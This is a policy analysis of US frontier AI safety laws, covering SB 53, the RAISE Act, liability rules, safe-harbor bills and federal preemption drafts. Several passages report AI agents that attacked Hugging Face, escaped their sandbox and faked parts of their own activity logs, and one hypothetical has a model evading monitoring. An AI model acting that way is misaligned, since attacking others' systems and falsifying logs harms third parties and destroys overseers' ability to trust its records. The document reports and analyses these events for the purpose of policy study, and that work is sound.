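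Even in Massachusetts, some of the reported improvement may not have meant cleaner water. In a second study, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found signs that utilities had avoided violating the bacteria rule by taking extra samples, which lowered the share that tested positive. An AI company that picks its own tests has more freedom to improve its results this way than a water utility does.

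### The fines and the $300 million precaution

A developer that skips the $300 million precaution owes nothing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act unless it promised the precaution in its framework. Even then, it saves $300 million and risks a $1 million fine.

Fines for repeated violations could add up to the precaution's $300 million cost. That would take 300 violations under SB 53. It would take 101 under the RAISE Act, where each violation after the first can cost $3 million ($1 million + 100 × $3 million = $301 million). If a court treated each day without the promised precaution as a separate violation, New York's fines could pass $300 million in a little over three months. Neither statute specifies whether a court may count violations that way.

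The table assumes a model with $1 billion of training compute, the figure used earlier for SB 1047.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main conduct fined | Breaking one's own framework; not publishing or reporting; false statements | Same | Breaching a safety duty, including reasonable care, if this causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $100 million |
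| Violations needed to reach $300 million | 300 | 101 | 2 |
| Fine for omitting a precaution the developer never promised | None | None | Possible |

SB 1047 came closer to punishing the omission itself. A developer that refused to spend $300 million on a precaution worth $1 billion would probably have failed to take reasonable care. But the fine also depended on harm or an imminent threat. If the catastrophe is the only harm in question, and its chance is 1 percent, the expected fine for a first violation is

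0.01 × $100 million = $1 million.

If the same carelessness also had a 50 percent chance of causing some smaller harm, the expected fine would rise to about $50 million, only a sixth of the cost of the precaution. So even SB 1047's fines would not have given a developer enough financial reason to take it. The power to ask a court to block a release would have mattered much more. A developer that expects its next model to earn $2 billion a month loses over $300 million if a judge delays the release by five days.

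Defenders of the small fines usually reply that bad publicity costs a company more than the fine does. OpenAI's response after its agents attacked Hugging Face offers some support for this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company paused some internal work on its upcoming model Astra until it had stronger security. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." No fine forced it to spend the money. But OpenAI acted after a very public break-in, so its response is weaker evidence of what a company would do before one.

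### Self-written rules and the power to stop a release

The most common objection to SB 53 is that developers set their own standards. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) raised it while the bill was pending, noting that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Supporters answer that officials could not have written better standards in 2025, and that comparing the companies' frameworks would show lawmakers which practices to require later. That answer is reasonable for a first law, but it gets weaker each year that lawmakers don't set standards.

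It is even harder to check whether developers keep their promises. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the same paper, Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough."

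The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an example of what happens without a right to inspect. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could look only at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or how well the company had responded. An official enforcing a law that requires companies to follow their safety plans would most want answers to those questions.

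An auditor with legal powers could question frontier developers. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed legislation relating to independent audits in the 2026 session. Days later, he asked experts to study audits as part of his executive order on AI, so it seems to be an open question whether frontier developers should have to undergo them.

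Critics also doubt that attorneys general have the staff for this work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)), and New York has announced its own unit. A disclosure law is easier for them to enforce than SB 1047 would have been. A lawyer can use the promise and the company's records to prove that a developer skipped a promised test, but the state would need experts to prove that a model was unreasonably dangerous.

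Such experts are scarce, and the companies hire many of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out SB 53, lists where its contributors went afterward. One joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the 2025 working group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went to OpenAI.

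Nothing in SB 53 itself adequately answers the objection that nobody can stop a release. The attorney general could try California's unfair competition law, which lets officials seek court orders against business practices that break other statutes. Such an order might force a developer to run a test it had promised, but it would be of little use against a developer that had kept every promise and was about to release a dangerous model.

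In early September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Wiener, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and an Illinois legislator called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Wiener and Bores were among the people who had done most to pass the state laws, and they were asking companies to voluntarily take steps that those laws could not require.

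### SB 53's first eleven months

Most of the large American developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. Many companies had promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Supporters of the bill presented this as an advantage, and Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that it was "building on AI companies' voluntary commitments."

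SB 53 led to some new documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company that divides its promises this way can argue that the state may enforce only those in the compliance framework.

California has no register of frameworks, and its officials have been unsure how well developers are complying. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported.

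Independent ratings are not encouraging. The Future of Life Institute, which wants stricter laws, regularly publishes an index grading AI companies on safety. The December 2025 edition, published just before SB 53 took effect, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI grades in the D range. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that by July 2026 the institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition probably explains much of this, though such retreats are also what one would expect if companies can be fined for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it.

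#### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known test of the duty to follow a framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put the model in the high-risk category but, according to the Midas Project, released it without those safeguards.

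According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

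The complaint shows how well outside checking can work, since a small group found what looked like a broken promise by comparing two public documents. It also shows how a developer can benefit from writing its own rules ambiguously. Courts often read an ambiguous contract clause against the party that drafted it, but they tend to read penalty laws narrowly, so a company facing a fine would argue that the ambiguity should count in its favor.

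Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is," according to Fortune. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. It does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine since.

#### Incident reports and investigations

The number of critical safety incidents that developers have reported to the state is not public. The first anonymized summaries of these incidents are due in 2027, as are the attorney general's first anonymized summaries about whistleblowers.

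At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Later that month, according to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes Snow's conclusion less certain, because faking logs might count as the kind of deception that developers must report. The office nonetheless told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

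The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to announce it. Ziosi and her colleagues now list fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needs to make.

Attorneys general did act, but mostly under older laws. California's Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarizing a Politico story, reports that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. SB 53 is not on that list. Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI, made when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement may give him more power over OpenAI than SB 53 does, but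 it binds no other developer.

Alabama has no frontier AI statute, but its attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into OpenAI under consumer protection law. He and other attorneys general had already sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The letter was not a court order, but they demanded more than SB 53 lets California require.

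It is hard to find a safety practice that SB 53 clearly caused in its first eleven months. The frameworks, the reports on new models and the outside investigation of OpenAI all had voluntary precedents, but the law changed their legal status. Journalists could already have reported a gap between OpenAI's framework and its conduct in 2025, but in 2026 such a gap was also a possible violation of state law. Some effects may not be public, such as a test that a company ran because its lawyers insisted, or a warning in the confidential summaries that developers send to the state.

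By August, OpenAI was asking California for a stronger law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might be needed anyway. The rules would give OpenAI little protection of that kind if they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's main duties do. Required monitoring would also cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began, before the most capable model involved had been released.

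## Could disclosure duties and liability strengthen each other?

If a pathogen killed 200 people, their families could not sue a developer for violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They could still sue for negligence or a defective product, and the documents those laws require might be some of their best evidence. But a developer that expects a jury to read its safety framework has a reason to put less in it.

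### Published plans and incident reports as evidence

Suppose the chatbot in the pathogen case belonged to Alder, the imaginary developer that promised to have independent biologists test each new model. The families have to show that Alder could reasonably have done more. If a smaller competitor's framework describes a filter for questions about making viruses more dangerous, Alder will struggle to argue that such a filter is impractical. Alder's own framework is even more useful to the families, because Alder will struggle to argue that a test it publicly promised was unnecessary. Courts restrict hearsay, but a plaintiff can normally use a company's own statements against it.

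Incident reports help show what the developer knew. If Alder told the state in March that its model had evaded monitoring, it could not easily claim in June that nobody had foreseen the problem. The report could also support punitive damages.

The families could not get the report from the state, because both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. They could ask Alder for its own copy in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. Neither law makes the reports confidential in litigation or bars them as evidence, and both preserve existing remedies.

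The RAISE Act seems written with such suits in mind. The final text from the New York State Senate allows a large developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a fine without proving any harm, so this provision matters mostly when someone sues for damages.

### When breaking a statute counts as fault

In California, a broken promise could also shift the burden of proof. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669* gives the four things a plaintiff must show before a court presumes that the defendant was negligent:

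- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation was a proximate cause of death or of injury to a person or property;
- lawmakers meant the rule to prevent that kind of event;
- they meant it to protect people like the victim.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it acted as an ordinarily prudent person would have.

If Alder skipped the biologists' test, the families would argue that it violated a statute, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. Alder would reply that it broke only a document it had written itself. It could cite a January 2025 appeals court decision, described in Horvitz & Levy's *Violation of conditional use permit is not negligence per se* (2025), which held that a business does not trigger the presumption of negligence by breaking the terms of its permit. The families' best answer is that the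 duty to follow the framework comes from SB 53 itself.

Alder could also dispute the law's purpose. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care." It also mentioned protecting the public and the danger of malicious use, so a judge could rule for either side. Even if the judge sided with the families on this point, they would have to prove that the test would have prevented the deaths. A late incident report would rarely support the presumption, because the delay itself seldom causes an injury.

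Alder could obey the law and still be found negligent. Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, a standard California jury instruction, quotes an appeals court decision stating that compliance "does not prove the absence of negligence." If Alder had promised very little and kept its word, the families could still sue for ordinary negligence.

New York's ordinary rule is stricter on defendants. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that driving a buggy at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself, unless the driver had an excuse. New York courts still apply this rule when a defendant violates a state statute that imposes a specific duty, but they treat violating a regulation only as evidence of negligence. If DIGIT, the state's AI office, wrote a more detailed reporting rule, breaking it would therefore count for less in a lawsuit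 than breaking the RAISE Act itself.

Because the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, Alder would argue that treating a violation as automatic negligence would create one indirectly. New York courts have sometimes accepted this argument about other statutes. Alder could also cite *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), in which the state's highest court refused to hold an opera house liable for breaking an internal rule that went beyond ordinary care. The families would reply that the case differs because no statute required the opera house to follow its rule.

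The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) requires courts to treat an AI system that violates an applicable product safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. A similar provision covers warnings. Compliance is only evidence in the developer's favor. Lanphear called this lopsided and noted that the European Union's new directive only presumes a defect after a violation. But the Act's rule closely follows the 1998 *Restatement*, so it is not a burden invented for AI.

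The rule might not turn a violation of SB 53 into a defect. The Act does not define "product safety statute," and its test is whether the system complied, whereas SB 53 regulates what the developer does and publishes. A developer that skips a promised test violates SB 53, but that does not make its model noncompliant. SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model would have been a better match. The rule also applies only to negligent design and warning claims, not to strict liability.

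### Why a developer might write less

The more useful a framework is to plaintiffs, the more a specific promise can cost. If a court awarded $5 million for each of the 200 deaths, Alder would owe $1 billion. Suppose that a broken promise raised the families' chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent. Alder's expected damages after such an attack would rise by

0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million,

which is a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine. This gives Alder a much better reason to keep the promise, and also a better reason never to make it.

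A vague framework is also risky in court. If Alder's competitors all describe outside testing in detail and Alder gives it one sentence, the families will compare the documents in front of the jury. That pressure disappears if every developer's lawyers recommend vagueness, since the jury would then have no detailed framework to compare with Alder's.

Liability may do more harm to incident reports. Each one must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a lawyer would see that explanation as a signed admission. In a close case, the developer would therefore face less legal risk by concluding that the event does not qualify.

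There seems to be no study of how fear of lawsuits affects AI safety frameworks or incident reports. The nearest evidence comes from companies' forecasts to investors. In 1995 Congress protected these forecasts from many shareholder suits if they came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies and found that they issued more forecasts after the change, though the late 1990s boom may explain part of the increase. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 shareholder suits over disclosures and found that companies tended to disclose less after being sued. Forecasts are voluntary, but SB 53 requires a framework, so an AI developer would be more likely to cut detail than to stay silent.

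In other fields, Congress has kept some safety information out of lawsuits. After states complained that their lists of dangerous roads could be used against them, it barred plaintiffs from using safety data that states had collected for a federal road program. A 2005 law protects the safety reports that hospitals send to specialist organizations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A state could do the same for AI incidents by protecting the report and leaving the model's logs open to discovery. Developers would then have less to fear from reporting, and victims would lose access only to the company's own account of what went wrong.

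Judges have sometimes been less worried. American courts normally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies will not hesitate to make repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court declined to apply that rule to strict product liability. The court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product unimproved, and invite more suits, just to avoid creating evidence. That reasoning is persuasive for frequent accidents but weaker for a catastrophe, which a developer may think will never happen.

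### Immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a safe harbor in June 2025 for AI used by licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a developer would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes while a professional is serving a client.

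To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification. The card covers the system's training data, tests, limits and safeguards. The specification includes the hidden instructions the system receives, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers, none of which SB 53 requires. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures. A developer that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose the protection.

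Suppose a doctor asks an AI system for a child's dose, gets a figure ten times too high and prescribes it. If the developer met the conditions for immunity, the parents could sue the doctor but not the developer. If the developer discovered that the system often got children's doses wrong, it would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for any harm that the missing update caused.

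In her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that the RISE Act grants "blanket immunity" and argued that professionals should verify an AI system's output. That is sensible when a doctor can look up a recommended dose, but less so when the doctor cannot check the system's reasoning. The bill also rewards publication more than care. A developer could honestly describe mediocre testing and keep its immunity, as long as its model card was as rigorous as its competitors' and it had not been reckless. The bill would do little about catastrophes such as the release of an engineered pathogen, because the person making the pathogen would not be a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

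In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have given frontier developers a safe harbor from liability for "critical harms," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

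A developer would have been protected if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report with the model. Several provisions made these conditions easier to meet:

- A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.
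- A developer with a similar protocol would qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by letting a federal agency test its models under a suitable agreement.
- Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as compliance in Illinois, so a developer that obeyed SB 53 might have gained immunity there without doing anything more.

At $5 million per death, the threshold meant that a careless developer could have owed $495 million if its model caused 99 deaths, but nothing if it caused 100. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill instead uses the figure of 100 deaths to make developers strictly liable.

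Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach reduced serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined published plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

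Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that proving intent would be very hard and that fault typically does not matter when an activity is highly dangerous. Courts have not put AI development in that category, so negligence is the more likely comparison. SB 3444 would still have taken away the claim that victims of a careless developer are most likely to win. Weil called the exchange "pretty indefensible," since developers would give very little for nearly total protection. His point is strong because the bill let each developer write the protocol it had to follow. A developer seeking immunity would have been safest with a short protocol that was easy to obey, so this safe harbor would have encouraged the same vagueness as the fear of lawsuits.

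The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that cosponsored SB 53, said that 90 percent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll question, as the group described it, did not mention the exemption's conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no floor vote. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22 after repeated deadline extensions.

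Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). If courts admit these audits as evidence, the audits could help either side more than a company's own account of its practices would.

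### A bill that makes safety protocols part of the defect test

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute published on July 24, 2026, as a companion to its catastrophe bill, uses safety protocols in the opposite way. It would class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would apply the state's usual tests for a defect, but would also have to consider whether people could realistically control the model, whether its safety protocols were reasonable for its capabilities, and whether the testing before release was rigorous and independent enough.

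The bill lists many factors for judges and juries to consider, none of them decisive, without assigning them weights, so early verdicts would be hard to predict. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim, so a framework that satisfied SB 53 could still be used against the company that wrote it. The bill also confuses the safety of the product with the company's conduct, since a carelessly tested model may turn out to be safe. Victims would still have to prove that the defect caused their injury.

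The bill partly solves the problem that test results can become evidence against the company that ran the tests. Developers would have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer failed to produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case on the points they concerned. Poor testing would also count against a developer, so a company could not improve its legal position simply by choosing not to look for dangers.

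Now suppose that Alder promises in its framework an outside test before release, a filter for biological weapons and continuous monitoring of suspicious accounts. Alder runs the test and reports that 3 percent of attempts to get around the filter succeed. It releases the model anyway, and three months later it cuts the monitoring to save money. The man then gets past the filter, and his pathogen kills 200 people.

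| Evidence | Under SB 3444 | Under the model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Alder published its framework and ran the promised test | Helps Alder qualify for immunity | Helps Alder, but does not defeat the claim |
| Its report disclosed the 3 percent failure rate | Helps Alder qualify, unless the families can use it to prove recklessness | Helps the families show that Alder knew of the weakness |
| It promised monitoring and later cut it | Probably does not affect immunity, because Alder had to follow the protocol only before release | Helps the families show that monitoring was practical and that Alder's safeguards were inadequate |
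| Damages at $5 million per death | Nothing, unless Alder was reckless | $1 billion, if the families prove a defect and causation |

Alder's lawyers would introduce the framework under SB 3444 to get the case dismissed, whereas under the model bill the families' lawyers would introduce it to show what Alder knew and what it could have done.

SB 3444 would give Alder no reason to promise monitoring after release in its next framework, since immunity would not depend on it. Under the model bill, Alder could delete the promise, which would leave the next plaintiffs without a useful piece of evidence. But the court would still have to consider whether Alder monitored its model well enough, so Alder would gain less from deleting the promise than from restoring the monitoring.

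## Would Congress replace the state statutes or copy them?

The House's frontier AI drafts of June and July 2026 copied much of SB 53 and would have stopped states from enforcing their own versions. By December, the main bills kept the duties copied from SB 53 but no longer blocked stricter state laws.

### Minimums, ceilings and temporary bans

A valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can decide how far it goes. Suppose Congress requires every electric heater to have a tip-over switch. If that rule is a minimum, or floor, Texas can also require a smoke sensor, but if it is a ceiling, Texas cannot add requirements. Under a moratorium, Texas could not regulate heaters at all for some years, even if Congress had no heater rule of its own.

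The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99 to 1.

The AI LEAD Act would displace a state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states give people stronger protection, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would stay in force. Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft would bar state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which is the subject those two statutes cover. It would preserve generally applicable law, including the common law of torts.

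That exception matters because a ceiling can bar injury suits as well as state regulations. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a heart patient sued over a catheter that burst during surgery. Congress had prohibited states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that tort duties count as requirements. Because federal officials had approved the catheter, the patient could not sue over its design.

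Even an express exception may not save every suit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety statute preserved tort suits, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraints. The Court rejected her claim because allowing it would have taken that choice away.

### The executive order and the White House framework

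On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order asked White House advisers to propose a national law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except in areas such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

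An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that week. The task force has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. It does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

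A suit claiming that SB 53 burdens interstate commerce would have to overcome *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The First Amendment may offer a better argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. California would answer that SB 53 requires a company to disclose information about the safety of its own product, which is closer to an ordinary product disclosure.

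In the legislative framework it published on March 20, 2026, the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, and opposed creating a new federal agency to do so instead. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. But the White House also asked Congress to prevent states from penalizing developers when a third party breaks the law using their models.

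That last recommendation could decide the earlier case of the man who made a pathogen with a chatbot's help. If "penalize" covers only fines, the victims' families could still sue the developer for negligence. If it also covers damages, they could lose their state-law claims, because the man's act was a crime. The framework is a set of recommendations and doesn't settle the point. The administration's view may also have changed, because Treasury Secretary Bessent endorsed liability for developers six months later.

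### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days earlier.

The draft's safety duties came largely from the states. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits, and they could not punish whistleblowers. They would also have to hire federally licensed organizations to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would run the system. Its authorized budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American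 AI Act (discussion draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce the federal rules.

In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer does or directs before deployment, and concludes that the clause could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said instead that the draft would "federalize" those laws, though the result would be much the same for a company or a state official.

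The federal duties on frameworks and audits would also expire after three years. If Congress renewed neither the duties nor the preemption, California could enforce SB 53 again, unless it had repealed the law. The draft preserved the common law, including product liability claims, so families could have continued to sue over a defective chatbot.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that it would take away the states' tools and rely on federal oversight that does not yet exist, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. The article also reports a poll by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. In the poll, 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed their efforts to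 "weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. Because the question used the word "weaken," the result is weak evidence of opinion on preemption in general.

Safety groups disagreed about the value of the new duties. One told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed. But he thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

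In November 2025, before the draft appeared, 36 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws.

### What the July FRONTIER Act copied and added

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

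SB 53 and the RAISE Act are so alike that the current patchwork of state rules is small. The industry's stronger argument is that fifty legislatures could eventually write fifty different audit rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. But it would correct one of SB 53's main weaknesses by counting stolen model weights or a loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face that same month would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

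The bill also has two size classes of its own, measured over the previous 36 months together with affiliates:

- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

A startup that had raised a lot of money but sold little could therefore count as large, which it could not under SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold but not lower them, so Congress would have to act again if small models became dangerous.

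Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The under secretary would have 180 days to write them. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. SB 53 leaves open whether fines accrue daily. At the maximum federal fine, a developer that broke a promise to take a $300 million precaution would owe as much after 300 days as the precaution would have cost.

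Very large developers would also have to give a licensed "independent verification organization" access to their records, staff and systems. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were good enough, including for models used only in-house. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test is more lenient than it sounds. Take the earlier example of a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and suppose that its expected benefits are $50 billion. The expected loss is

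0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model passes. The $300 million precaution would reduce the expected loss by another $1 billion. Learned Hand's negligence formula would require it. The FRONTIER Act's test would not, because the model already passes without it. The under secretary could still require such a precaution through the minimum standards, if those standards can reach beyond what a framework must describe.

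#### The power to stop a model

The July bill would also give officials a power that the state statutes lack. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The process would have three stages:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
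2. The developer may ask for a hearing within 10 days. The secretary has to justify the order and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it with fresh findings.

The developer could normally go to court only after the final order. If it expected to earn $2 billion a month from the model, a 45-day suspension could cost it about $3 billion, ten times the cost of the precaution. Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, for a willful violation, up to ten years in prison.

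The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe itself is not close. Since every catastrophic risk is already "foreseeable and material," the secretary could claim power over almost any model that posed one, though a judge might give "imminent" its usual, narrower meaning. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

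#### Which state laws the July bill would have displaced

The bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because the law has been in force since January 2026. But the bill prohibited states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' summary would support companies arguing that the ban covers SB 53.

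Oddly, the clause more clearly displaced mild state laws than strict ones. A ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047, is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement, so a state could have argued that it was free to enact such a ban. The developer would have replied, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the state was upsetting a balance Congress had chosen.

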